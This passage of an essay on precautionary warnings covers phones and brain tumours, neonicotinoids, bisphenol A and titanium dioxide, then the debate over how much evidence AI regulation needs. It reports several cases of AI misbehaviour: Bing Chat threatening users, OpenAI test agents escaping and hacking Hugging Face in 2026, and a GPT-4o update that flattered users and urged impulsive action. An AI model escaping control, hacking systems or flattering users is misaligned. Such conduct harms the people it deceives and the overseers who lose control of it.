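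The evidence came from case-control studies, in which researchers ask people with brain tumours, and similar people without them, how much they have used a phone. *Mobile phone use and brain tumour risk*, the chapter by Hardell, Carlberg and Gee in the 2013 volume, gave an odds ratio of 2.5 (95% confidence interval 1.8 to 3.3) for glioma, a type of brain tumour, after more than ten years of mobile phone use. Lennart Hardell, a Swedish cancer specialist, had led the studies behind that figure, so he was defending his own work.

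The other main source was Interphone, a study in 13 countries that cost nearly €20 million, of which industry paid €5.5 million. It found a ratio of 1.40 for glioma (1.03 to 1.89) among people who had used a phone for at least 1,640 hours, or about half an hour a day for ten years. But some of the national results suggested that phones protected people from tumours. The investigators disagreed so strongly about the findings that the combined results came out four years after the national ones. They reported signs of a higher risk among the heaviest users, but said that biases and errors prevented them from concluding that phones were the cause.

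Phones are unlikely to prevent cancer, so the apparent protection was probably due to bias. In some countries only about 40% of the healthy people whom Interphone approached took part. If phone users were more willing to take part than others, the study would have hidden a real risk. Hardell's response rates of around 90% largely avoided that problem, but patients looking for an explanation may still overestimate their phone use, which would exaggerate the risk.

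In 2011 the World Health Organization's International Agency for Research on Cancer classed radio waves as "possibly carcinogenic", mainly because of these two sets of studies. The next year Italy's Supreme Court upheld compensation for a businessman who developed a tumour after using wireless phones for 12 years. Belgium later banned the sale of phones designed for children under seven. Hardell and colleagues complained that most governments hardly reacted.

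They also argued that it was too early for reassurance. Fewer than 10% of Interphone's patients had used a phone for more than ten years, and nobody could have identified even tobacco as a carcinogen within ten years of its introduction. That was a good argument in 2013, but it has become much weaker now that people have used phones for longer.

Nearly everyone in New Zealand had a mobile phone by 2006. If ten years of use multiplied the risk of glioma by 2.5, the number of cases should have roughly doubled by 2020. *Health risks of radiofrequency electromagnetic fields, and the World Health Organization's programme* (Elwood and Karipidis, 2026) reports that the rate among people aged 10 to 69 instead fell slightly between 1995 and 2020. Elwood and Karipidis calculated that the figures ruled out a 15% increase in risk for all users, even if tumours took 20 years to appear. A 2.5-fold risk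 confined to the most exposed tenth of the population would also raise the total by 15%, so a smaller effect in a small group could still escape notice.

Hardell and colleagues had objected in advance to using national figures, because other causes of brain tumours might change over the same period. Such a change could hide a small effect, but it could hide a doubling only if some unknown cause of brain tumours had declined enormously just as phones spread.

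The WHO commissioned a set of reviews in 2019. In the review on cancer in people, *The effect of exposure to radiofrequency fields on cancer risk* (2024), Karipidis, Baaken and colleagues examined 63 studies and found no increase in brain cancer among phone users. They had moderate confidence in this result, the highest grade the method allows for observational studies. A separate study avoided the problem of faulty memory by asking more than 250,000 people about their phone use and then following them. It found no increased risk either, Pappas reported in *RFK, Jr., is focusing attention on electromagnetic fields* (*Scientific American*). A study of 899 young patients in 14 countries also found no increased risk.

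Hardell and six others, including Frank and Moskowitz, replied that the WHO review had serious flaws in a comment titled *The Systematic Review on RF-EMF Exposure and Cancer by Karipidis et al*. Other critics pointed out that some reviewers also belonged to the International Commission on Non-Ionizing Radiation Protection (ICNIRP), which writes the exposure guidelines that most countries follow. Ken Karipidis is its vice-chair. The overlap is a good reason to check the review's methods, but it cannot explain the flat national cancer rates.

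### Radio waves and cancer in rats

However, the WHO's review of animal experiments concluded that radio waves increase cancer in animals (Mevissen et al., 2025, *Effects of radiofrequency electromagnetic field exposure on cancer in laboratory animal studies*). The evidence was strongest for gliomas and for malignant schwannomas of the heart, which are tumours of the cells that surround nerves.

One of the most important experiments was a US National Toxicology Program study that cost more than $30 million and ended in 2018. At the highest dose of one type of phone signal, 6 of 90 male rats developed heart schwannomas, compared with none of the 90 unexposed rats. Rats at that dose absorbed 6 watts per kilogram over their whole bodies for about nine hours a day. International guidelines allow the public 0.08 watts per kilogram over the whole body and 2 watts per kilogram in the head.

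Germany's radiation protection office rejected the review's conclusion, and a group led by Karipidis called the analysis flawed. Critics objected that the review emphasised isolated positive results and departed from the method published beforehand. Meike Mevissen's team answered both groups, and she told a Swiss journalist that the WHO had tried to manipulate the team's work. Microwave News' *Systematic Review Pointing to Cancer Risk Downloaded Some 28,000 Times in 2025* (2026), from a newsletter that is often critical of ICNIRP, notes that the German office is ICNIRP's main sponsor. Mevissen's team called it "particularly complex" to apply the animal results to people. Nobody knows how radio waves would cause cancer, so it is unclear which measure of dose matters.

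In January 2026 Japanese and Korean teams reported two smaller experiments designed to check the American result. In the Japanese experiment, Imaida, Kawabe and colleagues (2026, *The International Collaborative Animal Study of mobile phone radiofrequency radiation carcinogenicity*) exposed male rats to radio waves from before birth until the age of two. They used 4 watts per kilogram instead of 6 because the higher dose had slightly warmed the American rats. A second group lived in the same kind of chamber with no radio waves, and a third lived in ordinary cages.

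| Tumour | Ordinary cages (70 rats) | Chamber, no exposure (70 rats) | Exposed (68 rats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart schwannoma | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Glioma | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The Korean team found no increase in cancer either. But the Japanese experiment's one tumour in 68 rats is compatible with a true rate of up to about 8%, so it cannot rule out the rate of nearly 7% that the Americans saw at a higher dose. The teams had planned to combine their data, which would have given a better answer, but neither paper did. At least four exposed rats in Korea died early, for reasons that remain unexplained. The two studies weaken the American finding but don't refute it.

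National agencies describe much the same evidence very differently. In October 2025 the French health and safety agency, ANSES, said it was "not possible to conclude" whether radio waves cause cancer in the brain or several other organs. Australia's radiation protection agency, ARPANSA, titled its 2026 summary *ANSES finds no relationship between radiofrequency exposure and cancer*. "Not possible to conclude" is the lowest grade of risk on the French scale, and ARPANSA complained that the phrase makes a thoroughly studied cancer sound as uncertain as one researchers have hardly examined. The complaint is reasonable, but ARPANSA claimed more in its headline than ANSES did.

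IARC has not revisited its 2011 classification of radio waves, though its advisers urged it in 2019 to do so by 2024. In 2024 a new panel again gave radio waves high priority, but for the second half of 2025–2029, according to EMF-Portal. IARC (2026) lists meetings up to October 2027 in its July newsletter, and none is about radio waves. The WHO's overall assessment is also still to come. In September 2026 the US health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., asked people who believed that phones or Wi-Fi had harmed them to send in their stories. Such stories cannot settle whether phones are harmful, because some phone users would get brain tumours even if phones were harmless.

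The evidence from people matters most here, and it makes a large risk of brain tumours very unlikely, so the warning looks weaker than it did in 2013. The advice to use a headset may still have been sensible, because a headset cost so little that even a small chance of preventing tumours would have justified the advice under the *C*/*H* rule.

### Neonicotinoids and the French beekeepers

In the summer of 1994 French beekeepers noticed that many of their bees were not returning to the hive. Others hovered in front of it, apparently disoriented, or gathered in small groups on the ground. That year farmers had begun to sow sunflower seeds coated with Gaucho, made by the German company Bayer. Its active ingredient, imidacloprid, is a neonicotinoid, one of a group of insecticides that attack the nervous system. The chemical spreads from the seed through the growing plant and protects it from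 pests, but a little also reaches the nectar and pollen.

Maxim and van der Sluijs collected the beekeepers' reports in *Seed-dressing systemic insecticides and honeybees*, written for the 2013 volume. Sunflower honey yields in affected apiaries had previously varied by only about 10% from year to year, but they fell by 40% to 70%. Winter losses reached 30% to 50% of hives instead of the usual 5% to 10%. The figures came largely from the beekeepers and could not show what had caused the losses, but they were a good reason to investigate.

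Bayer's field trials found no risk. The method its scientists had used in 1993 could not detect imidacloprid below 10 parts per billion. When publicly funded researchers began their own work in 1997–98, the agriculture ministry told them not to look below that level. Bayer's representatives sat on the committee that drew up the research plan. A technical institute for oilseed crops had already estimated that finding the chemical in nectar would require a detection limit of about 1.4 parts per billion. Later measurements showed about 3.3 parts per billion in sunflower pollen and 1.9 in nectar, both too low to detect under the ministry's limit.

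The standard safety test was also unsuitable. It measured the dose that kills half of a group of bees within 48 hours, which works for sprays that leave dead bees outside the hive, but the beekeepers were describing bees that got lost. In 1997 Bayer scientists put the lowest concentration with an observed effect at 5,000 parts per billion. Within three years, Bayer-funded studies of subtler effects had lowered it to 20, and public researchers reported effects at 3. The laboratories used different tests, so the numbers are not strictly comparable, but the lowest are close to the concentrations bees were eating.

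Some researchers came under pressure. One said that Bayer had threatened to sue for defamation, and another that managers had asked for a change of subject. The beekeepers' main question was whether Gaucho was harming bees in areas with a lot of treated sunflowers and maize. The official committee on pesticide safety avoided it. In 2002 the committee addressed a claim nobody had made, saying it could not show that Gaucho on maize was solely responsible for all the colony losses in France.

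The agriculture minister suspended Gaucho on sunflowers in January 1999 without waiting for agreement, and France suspended it on maize in 2004. Beekeepers went on reporting sick colonies after the first ban. Treated maize, residues in the soil and a second insecticide, fipronil, may have been responsible, but the continuing losses could also have meant that imidacloprid was not the main cause. Bayer disputed the chapter's account, and the European Environment Agency printed the company's comments with the authors' reply.

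In January 2013, the month the second volume appeared, the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) reported that imidacloprid and two other neonicotinoids, clothianidin and thiamethoxam, posed risks to bees. From that December the European Union banned all three on crops that attract bees. In 2018, after EFSA had confirmed that most outdoor uses were risky, the EU confined them to permanent greenhouses. Bayer challenged the 2013 restrictions in court and lost its final appeal in 2021.

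Large field trials have since supported the warning, though more clearly for wild bees than for honeybees. In a 2015 study in *Nature*, Maj Rundlöf and colleagues compared eight pairs of Swedish oilseed rape fields, with one field in each pair sown with seeds coated in clothianidin. There were fewer wild bees near the treated fields, and bumblebee colonies there grew less. Honeybee colonies showed no significant difference. In 2017 Ben Woodcock and colleagues reported a trial in three countries, funded largely by Bayer and its competitor Syngenta. Honeybee colonies near treated fields did worse in Hungary but somewhat better in Germany. Wild bees reproduced less where their nests contained more neonicotinoid residue. These results show that neonicotinoids can harm bees, but not that Gaucho caused most of the French losses in the 1990s.

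The bans also had large gaps. EU law lets a country authorise a banned pesticide for up to 120 days in an emergency, and many countries did so repeatedly for sugar beet, which farmers harvest before it flowers. France passed a law to allow this after a virus spread by aphids cut its 2020 beet harvest by about 30%. In January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that countries could not use the emergency procedure for treated seeds that the EU had expressly banned. Britain, which had left the EU, kept granting exemptions for beet until it refused one in January 2025. In July 2025 the French parliament voted to readmit acetamiprid, a neonicotinoid still legal elsewhere in the EU, but the Constitutional Council struck down the measure in August. Since March 2026, stricter EU limits on residues of clothianidin and thiamethoxam have also applied to imported food.

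It is harder to say how much the restrictions helped. Researchers who surveyed farmers in eight EU regions after the 2013 ban found that many had switched to other insecticides, often pyrethroids, which can also harm bees.

### Bisphenol A and the 20,000-fold change

Bisphenol A is used in hard clear plastics and the linings of food cans, and traces of it get into food. It mimics the hormone oestrogen. In the 2013 volume, Andreas Gies and Ana Soto warned that even low doses might disturb development, with effects that appear only much later, when the chemical has left the body. They also noted that industry-sponsored and independent studies tended to reach different conclusions. By then the EU had banned bisphenol A in babies' bottles.

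For such a chemical, regulators set a tolerable daily intake, the amount a person can consume every day for life without appreciable risk. In 2015 EFSA set a temporary limit for bisphenol A of 4 micrograms per kilogram of body weight. In April 2023 it lowered the limit to 0.2 *nanograms*, 20,000 times less. The main reason was an increase in certain immune cells in mice exposed to low doses. By the new standard, people with average exposure in every age group were consuming too much.

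Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment disagreed and proposed a limit of 200 nanograms, 1,000 times higher than EFSA's, based on lower sperm production in male rodents. It doubted that the immune cells were a reliable sign of harm to people. The European Medicines Agency also objected to basing a limit on a change in the body that nobody had shown to lead to disease. EFSA answered that such changes can come before illness and that waiting for illness would protect people less. The US Food and Drug Administration continued to consider the approved uses in food packaging safe. Its scientists had found few effects at low doses in a large rat study in 2018.

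EFSA and the German institute both wanted a stricter limit than the 4 micrograms set in 2015. The institute's figure, 200 nanograms, was a twentieth of that. EFSA and its European critics disagreed about how early in the chain from exposure to disease an effect should count as harm. More data may narrow the gap, but that part of the dispute is about how much proof to require.

The European Commission sided with EFSA and in December 2024 banned bisphenol A in materials that touch food. Most new products had to comply by 20 July 2026, while some, such as cans for fruit, vegetables and fish, have until January 2028. The ban also restricts other hazardous bisphenols. This is a sensible precaution because manufacturers had replaced bisphenol A with close relatives such as bisphenol S, which EU authorities have since found also disrupts hormones.

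The 2013 warning about bisphenol A now has stronger evidence that the chemical is biologically active at low doses, but it is still unsettled whether the amounts in food make people ill. IARC may evaluate whether bisphenols cause cancer, since its 2024 panel gave them high priority, according to Microwave News.

### Titanium dioxide and nanomaterials

Nanomaterials contain particles less than about 100 nanometres across, which can behave differently from larger particles of the same substance. Steffen Foss Hansen and four others warned in the 2013 volume that such materials were reaching the market faster than governments were testing them or adapting their laws. This was mainly a criticism of how governments handled a class of materials, not a prediction that every one would prove harmful, so later evidence can hardly prove it wrong.

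Titanium dioxide has been the most contested example. It is a white pigment that manufacturers used in sweets, chewing gum and sauces under the code E171, and up to half of its particles can be nano-sized. EFSA saw no safety concern in 2016, though it asked for more data. In 2017 French researchers reported early signs of tumour formation in the bowels of rats that had drunk water containing E171 for 100 days. France suspended the additive in 2020. In May 2021 EFSA said it could no longer consider E171 safe, because it could not rule out damage to DNA and therefore could not set a safe dose. The EU banned it in food in 2022 and gave companies six months to adapt.

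EFSA had not shown that E171 harmed anyone. It put the burden of proof on those who wanted to keep using a pigment that only made food look whiter or brighter. Under the *C*/*H* rule this is an easy case, because people lose little when a colouring is removed from food. Authorities in Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand looked at much the same evidence and saw no reason for a ban. In 2023 the joint expert committee of the WHO and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization also reaffirmed that the additive was safe.

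A separate dispute concerned inhaling the powder. In 2020 the EU classed certain titanium dioxide powders as a suspected carcinogen by inhalation, largely because of a study in which rats developed lung tumours after inhaling heavy doses. Manufacturers sued, arguing that the dust had overloaded the rats' lungs and that the tumours were therefore weak evidence about titanium dioxide itself.

In November 2022 the EU's General Court annulled the classification. It found that the expert committee had used the density of single particles to calculate how full the rats' lungs were. Clumps of particles are less dense and take up more space, so the committee had underestimated the overload. France and the Commission appealed. On 1 August 2025 the Court of Justice held that the lower court had gone too far in reviewing the science, but it upheld the annulment because the committee had not considered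 everything relevant.

The EU adopted both the cancer label and the food ban for titanium dioxide while the science was unsettled. The rulings removed the label but did not establish that the powder is safe to inhale. The food ban remains in place because it rests on a different assessment, about swallowing the particles.

### GM crops, hormones in rivers, ship paint and invasive species

The chapter on genetically modified (GM) crops argued that they suited large-scale farming of single crops, that patents on them stifled other innovation, and that poor farmers would gain more from methods built on local knowledge. A 2016 review by the US National Academies found no sign that food from GM crops was less safe than other food. It also found little evidence that the crops had made national yields grow faster, and it described herbicide-resistant weeds as a major problem. The findings on yields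 and weeds support some of the chapter's doubts about the benefits but do not settle which kind of farming is better. A 2015 EU law lets member states ban the growing of GM crops, and more than half have done so in all or part of their territory.

Ethinyl oestradiol, the synthetic hormone in many contraceptive pills, passes through sewage works into rivers and can feminise male fish at a few parts per trillion. Researchers wiped out most of the minnows in a Canadian lake by adding the hormone, then reported in 2015 that the population had recovered after they stopped. A 2014 study of English rivers found that roach populations were sustaining themselves even where many males were feminised. The effect on individual fish is well established, but the threat to populations in rivers is less clear. In 2015 the EU put the hormone on a monitoring list instead of setting a limit, and the Commission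 proposed a limit again in 2022. A 2024 EU law will make drug and cosmetics companies pay at least 80% of the cost of the extra sewage treatment it requires to remove such substances.

After European countries restricted tributyltin, a ship-paint ingredient that was devastating shellfish, manufacturers turned to "booster biocides". The 2013 volume warned that these could harm algae and corals. The warning has held up for at least one of them, cybutryne, which damages algae at very low concentrations. The EU refused to approve it for ship paint in 2016, and a worldwide ban took effect in 2023.

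The warning about invasive species is the least disputed. In 2023 an intergovernmental panel on biodiversity counted more than 3,500 harmful invasive species and put their cost at over $423 billion a year. The EU adopted its first general law on them in 2014. The law bans importing, keeping or selling listed species, and the list grew from 37 species in 2016 to 88 in 2022.

### The record by 2026

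| Warning in 2013 | Later evidence | Action taken |
|---|---|---|
| Mobile phones may cause brain tumours | Weaker | Very little |
| Neonicotinoids harm honeybees | Stronger, especially for wild bees | EU restrictions in 2013 and 2018, with many exemptions |
| Bisphenol A may be harmful at low doses | Unsettled | New EFSA limit in 2023; EU ban in food-contact materials |
| Nanomaterials are outrunning safety research and law | Unsettled for titanium dioxide | EU food ban in 2022; cancer classification annulled |
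| GM crops are a poor route to food security | Unsettled | National bans on growing them in much of the EU |
| Contraceptive hormone harms fish | Unsettled for whole populations | EU monitoring, but slow progress towards a limit |
| Booster biocides harm marine life | Stronger for cybutryne | EU ban in 2016, worldwide ban in 2023 |
| Invasive species are a growing threat | Stronger | EU law in 2014 |

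Only four of the eight warnings have a fairly clear outcome so far, and evidence for three of them has grown stronger. Three out of four is compatible with a true success rate for such warnings of anywhere from 19% to 99%. Depending on how the unsettled cases turn out, the final count could be anywhere from three to seven out of eight. These figures also ignore that some warnings were safer predictions than others. Invasive species were already doing obvious damage in 2013, while the link between phones and tumours was only a suspicion.

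Eight cases are enough to confirm that a credible warning can be wrong, as saccharin showed. The phone warning came from a public agency and cited published research, but it has lost most of its support.

The European Union took substantial action on all three of the warnings that grew stronger, but it also banned bisphenol A and E171 while other authorities disputed the risk, so its record is not good evidence that regulators can tell true warnings from false ones. The EU was also slow to act on a warning that proved right, first restricting neonicotinoids 19 years after the beekeepers' first reports.

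The table also cannot show how many hazards the agency missed. The 2013 volume, for example, had no chapter on PFAS, persistent chemicals that have since become one of Europe's largest pollution problems.

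## The dispute over how much evidence AI regulation needs

The European Union banned the food colouring E171 because its experts could not rule out harm, while other governments reviewed much the same studies and left it on sale. Legislators who want to regulate AI must also decide how much proof to require, with fewer studies to go on. In 2024 the argument centred on a California bill, SB 1047.

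State senator Scott Wiener's bill would have made developers of the largest AI models adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm. On 7 August 2024, *Letter to CA state leadership from Professors Bengio, Hinton, Lessig, & Russell* called the bill the "bare minimum" for effective regulation and pointed out that it did not require a licence. On the same day Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the US House science committee, urged Wiener to set the bill aside for further study.

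### The case for a high standard

Lofgren wrote in her letter (House Science Committee, 2024) that the science of AI safety was still in its infancy. The bill made developers liable for "critical harm", but nobody had written standard tests to show whether a model could cause it. She saw little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties, but ample evidence of discrimination and misinformation. She also expected developers to stop releasing models openly if they were liable for what other people did with them, which would hurt the smaller companies that build on those models.

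That September, seventeen academics argued more generally in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (Bommasani, Arora and colleagues, 2024) that "highly committal policy" should rest on evidence that meets "a high evidentiary standard". They feared that laws passed without a clear understanding of the risks might do more harm than good. They wanted researchers to measure *marginal risk*, the danger AI adds to that of existing tools such as search engines. If a model gives a would-be poisoner only the information a search engine would, its marginal risk is close to zero.

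In the meantime, they asked for more research, more transparency and an early-warning system that would combine laboratory tests with monitoring of real use. They also proposed a blueprint setting out in advance which findings should lead to which policies, something American officials lacked during the 1976 swine flu campaign. But they did not say how high the standard of evidence should be or which policies count as highly committal.

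Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he agreed that California should not wait for a major catastrophe before acting, but said that any regulation "must be based on empirical evidence and science". He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost rather than how people used them, and that smaller models might be just as dangerous. Wiener replied, in a press release from the California State Senate, that the governor was criticising the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough.

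Arvind Narayanan, who also signed the academics' statement, and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI Snake Oil* that no one can meaningfully estimate the probability of disaster from human-level AI, because there are no past cases to calibrate against. This is a serious objection to the *C*/*H* rule, which needs a probability. But it doesn't favour inaction, since an official who declines to regulate is also assuming that the risk is low enough to accept. The official can still work out how likely a disaster would have to be to justify a given precaution, and ask whether anyone can confidently put the probability below that.

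### Rules that produce evidence

The AI policy newsletter Transformer took the calls for evidence-based policy to imply that nobody has shown that AI poses catastrophic risks, so policy should not address them until somebody does. Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) argued in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* that this standard would systematically neglect some dangers because the available evidence is a biased sample.

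One source of bias in the evidence is that companies choose what to disclose. In February 2023 Microsoft's chatbot Bing Chat threatened some of its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, so outside researchers could not learn from it. Another source is that some harms are easier to measure than others. Researchers can readily detect a model's openly hostile statements about a group, but subtler prejudice in its choice of words is harder to find and often remains after training to remove the open hostility. The evidence also leaves out any kind of disaster that has not happened before.

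People who agree on a high standard of evidence still disagree about which risks meet it. Lofgren treated AI discrimination as proven, but Casper and colleagues quote Jacob Helberg, an adviser at a Stanford research centre, as saying there had been no "massive evidence" of it.

They answer by distinguishing two kinds of rule. *Substantive* regulation limits what developers may do with AI, like a ban on a food ingredient. *Process* regulation governs how they do it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Thin evidence can be a good reason to postpone a substantive rule, but it is a reason to adopt a process rule, because that helps to supply the missing evidence.

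Casper and colleagues list 15 goals of this second kind. Under their proposals, governments could require developers to:

- register their most advanced models, including those they use only internally;
- assess the risks of these models and have an independent party do the same;
- document whether they have a procedure for shutting a model down;
- report serious incidents promptly.

Another goal is to let courts compare a company's safety documents with its competitors', so that careless paperwork would become a legal liability. None of the seven jurisdictions they examined let courts do this. By their count, in February 2025 the European Union fully met nine of the 15 goals, and the United States met one by having a government AI safety institute.

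The *C*/*H* rule supports much of this. A reporting duty costs little, so even a small chance of preventing a disaster can justify it. Without such a duty, companies have a reason to keep dangers out of their records. Casper and colleagues quote legal advice warning firms that an engineer's email about a design flaw may later help the other side in court. But a report prevents no harm unless somebody acts on it. Casper and colleagues were also too quick to call the risk of unnecessary paperwork "practically negligible", because independent testing of an advanced model takes much more work than filling in a form.

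The two camps disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. The seventeen academics also wanted incident reporting and thought a registry of capable models might help, though they left open how far such measures should be compulsory.

Casper and colleagues also invited readers to guess which of three quotations came from the AI debate. One was from Lofgren and other members of Congress, one from a doctor who testified about tobacco in 1965, and one from the physicist Fred Singer, who argued against climate action in 1990. All three called the evidence too weak to justify acting. The similarity is a reason for caution but proves little, because people also say this when the evidence really is weak. For example, those who doubted that saccharin caused cancer in people were probably right. By 1965 there was strong evidence that smoking killed, whereas in 2024 no AI model had caused mass casualties.

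A more specific complaint was that five of the seventeen academics had not disclosed ties to companies that regulation might affect. One of them, listed under McGill University, was also vice-president of AI research at Meta. The article's website later included an acknowledgement that some authors had unlisted affiliations, but not the names of the companies. Readers should have known about these ties, though the ties do not make the argument wrong.

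### The California report

After the veto, Newsom asked three academic leaders for advice, which led to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Bommasani, its first lead writer, had also been the first author of the 2024 statement. The report said that evidence should be defined broadly, to include historical comparisons, simulations and deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave. It observed that nobody needs to see a nuclear weapon explode to predict that it would do extensive harm.

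The first case was the internet. In 1976 researchers reported 339 computer-related crimes with an average loss of $544,000, and warned that most operating systems were too complex and disorganised to secure easily. In 1988 a student released a self-copying program, the Morris worm, that infected 5 to 10% of machines online within a day. A court convicted the student, but the network went into commercial use with its weaknesses largely intact. By then too much depended on the original design to change it cheaply.

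The tobacco example centers on what smokers were told. The first federal warning label, in 1966, was a single line saying that smoking "may be hazardous". Tobacco companies had lobbied for a label that short and fought a South Dakota bill that would have put a skull and crossbones on every packet. Federal rules then overrode stronger state ones.

The third case was energy. A 1968 study for the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, linked carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. In 1980 the institute published a booklet that played down the danger, six months after an engineer told its internal task force that warming could "bring world economic growth to a halt". The report also wrongly presents the share of Exxon's projections that proved consistent with later warming as a measure of their accuracy.

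Bommasani and colleagues concluded from these cases that companies should have to publish more about their safety practices and testing. They argued that disclosure was not enough, because the tobacco companies had distorted evidence that was already public, and that outsiders must also be able to check what a company claims. Their "trust but verify" approach included third-party evaluation, legal protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, and a system for reporting harm after a model's release. In a 2024 transparency index, major developers scored an average of 31% on measures to reduce risk and 15% on the effects of their models after release.

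Like *Late Lessons*, the report draws its warnings from hazards that turned out to be real. It adds three examples of successful regulation (pesticides, building codes and seat belts) but no false alarm, so its cases cannot show how likely the feared harms from AI are. But the cases illustrate how much governments lose when only the company has the data. That is enough to support disclosure, which is worth having even if a fear proves groundless.

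### SB 53 and its first test

Wiener's next bill, SB 53, became law in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their safety protocols, protects employees who reveal serious dangers, and gives companies 15 days to report critical safety incidents. An analysis for the California State Assembly described the bill as "very light-touch" and much narrower than SB 1047. Winshell (2025) reported in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lobbying by the technology industry had weakened it. The law still selects developers by how much computing power they use, the kind of threshold Newsom had criticised the year before. A crude threshold matters less in a disclosure law, though, because at worst it requires a report from a company that should have been exempt.

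In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). Wiener said Newsom had made a mistake in vetoing SB 1047 and signing a narrower law. The law was intended to produce evidence, but its definition of an incident excluded this one, and Casper and colleagues' proposals could easily fail in the same way.

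In September Newsom ordered state agencies to develop new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed (CalMatters, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). California has also passed laws setting standards for independent audits of AI (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). New York and Illinois now have their own transparency and incident-reporting laws, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three states. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, complained in *California's AI contradiction* that an executive order Newsom signed 18 months after the veto lacked the analytical foundation he had demanded of SB 1047.

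### What commenters cite

American agencies invite public comments before they make rules, and companies could use these comments to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the industry can interpret. Legal scholars call this *information capture*. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of it in 40 federal consultations on AI. The researchers began with 13,698 comments and removed short ones, duplicates and mass campaigns, which left 2,664. They used a language model to extract the citations and checked its accuracy against comments they had labelled by hand.

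In comments of equal length, universities, civil society groups, government bodies and trade associations gave 1.7 to 2.4 times as many citations as businesses. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses, which mostly cited websites. About 42% of all citations to research were to papers that had not yet passed peer review, and this share did not differ significantly between types of commenter.

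More than half of the commenters cited their own organisation's work at least once, but 38 of the 779 accounted for 55% of all such citations. Those 38 included universities and civil society groups as well as companies. Tran and colleagues concluded that comments alone do little to support the idea of information capture. They also thought that citing so little evidence conflicted with industry's calls for evidence-based policy.

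That second conclusion is weaker than the first. AI companies publish many of their test results on their own websites, so a cited web page may be a detailed technical report. Many of those calling for evidence-based policy were academics, and most of the businesses in the sample do not develop advanced models. The study also did not measure whether any citation changed an official's mind, and companies can reach officials in other ways, such as lobbying and testimony to Congress.

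### Whether AI companies resemble tobacco companies

Technology companies pay for a lot of AI research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were among the 20 organisations with the most papers at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. An earlier study that Casper and colleagues cite found that a large majority of the computer science professors it examined had taken money from big technology companies or worked for them.

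In one respect, AI companies have more control over the evidence than tobacco companies had. Epidemiologists could study smokers without a manufacturer's permission, but outsiders can test an unreleased AI model only if its developer lets them, and few universities can afford the computing power to build a comparable one. Leaded petrol may be a closer parallel, since its makers conducted nearly all the research on it for 40 years. However, outsiders can test AI models once they are on sale, and can examine the inner workings of any that developers release in full.

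The lobbying against SB 53 is weaker evidence. It shows that companies wanted a milder law, which is legal and common, but it doesn't show that they were hiding what they knew.

AI companies differ most clearly from cigarette companies in what they say about the dangers of their products. For decades after 1953, the cigarette companies publicly denied that anyone had proved their product harmful. In 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. AI companies also publish unwelcome results. Bommasani and colleagues' report for California drew much of its evidence of growing danger from these results, including Anthropic's admission in May 2025 that it could not rule out that its new model needed stronger safeguards against helping people make weapons. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California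 to strengthen SB 53, a law it had opposed, according to Constantin's *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (2026).

AI Frontiers' *Smokescreen* offers the cynical explanation that company leaders stress the danger to present themselves as the only people who can handle it, and so gain influence over their own regulation. That may be true of some of them, but it is a different strategy from manufacturing doubt. A better objection is that a general warning about future AI does a company much less harm than admitting a fault in a product it is selling now. An executive can sincerely fear extinction and still play down a particular model's failings. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released new models without publishing risk assessments it had promised, including on loss of control (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated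 California's AI safety law with latest model releases*). If so, OpenAI was at fault for withholding information, but that is different from disputing evidence it knew to be sound.

On the public record, AI companies do much better than the cigarette makers did at publishing results against their own interests, but they do badly on who chooses the research questions. The most important test is whether their public statements match what they know privately, and the public record is not enough to settle that.

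Internal documents could show whether a company had manufactured doubt about the dangers of AI. An investigator would need to compare the company's dated test results and risk estimates with what it published and what its lobbyists told legislators at the time. If staff had privately judged a danger well established while the company called it speculative, that would be manufactured doubt. The accusation would fail if the private and public assessments matched, even if both turned out to be wrong. Research contracts would also help, because they would show whether a company could choose the questions or block publication.

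Researchers could start sooner by adapting Barnes and Bero's study of passive smoking to AI. They could collect papers on a disputed question, such as whether AI helps novices make biological weapons, and compare the conclusions by source of funding. The result would be harder to interpret than for tobacco, where the industry gained only from findings of no harm. An AI company might gain from such findings too, or from a finding that its technology is so powerful that only a few large firms should handle it.

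The tobacco industry's internal documents took more than 40 years and many lawsuits to become public. Audits could reveal much earlier what companies know and the public doesn't, but a company that expects outsiders to read its files may write less down. Requiring companies to run specified tests and keep the results would make that harder.

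## Two warnings inside OpenAI, 2025 and 2026

Outsiders rarely learn what an AI company's staff knew before something went wrong. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, has published accounts of two such cases, one in which a chatbot flattered its users and another in which AI agents broke into another company's computers. OpenAI chose what to disclose, but both accounts describe decisions that reflect badly on the company.

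### The flattering update

On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The new version was sycophantic, meaning too agreeable. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the fullest account, says the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI considered this a possible safety problem because many people had begun asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

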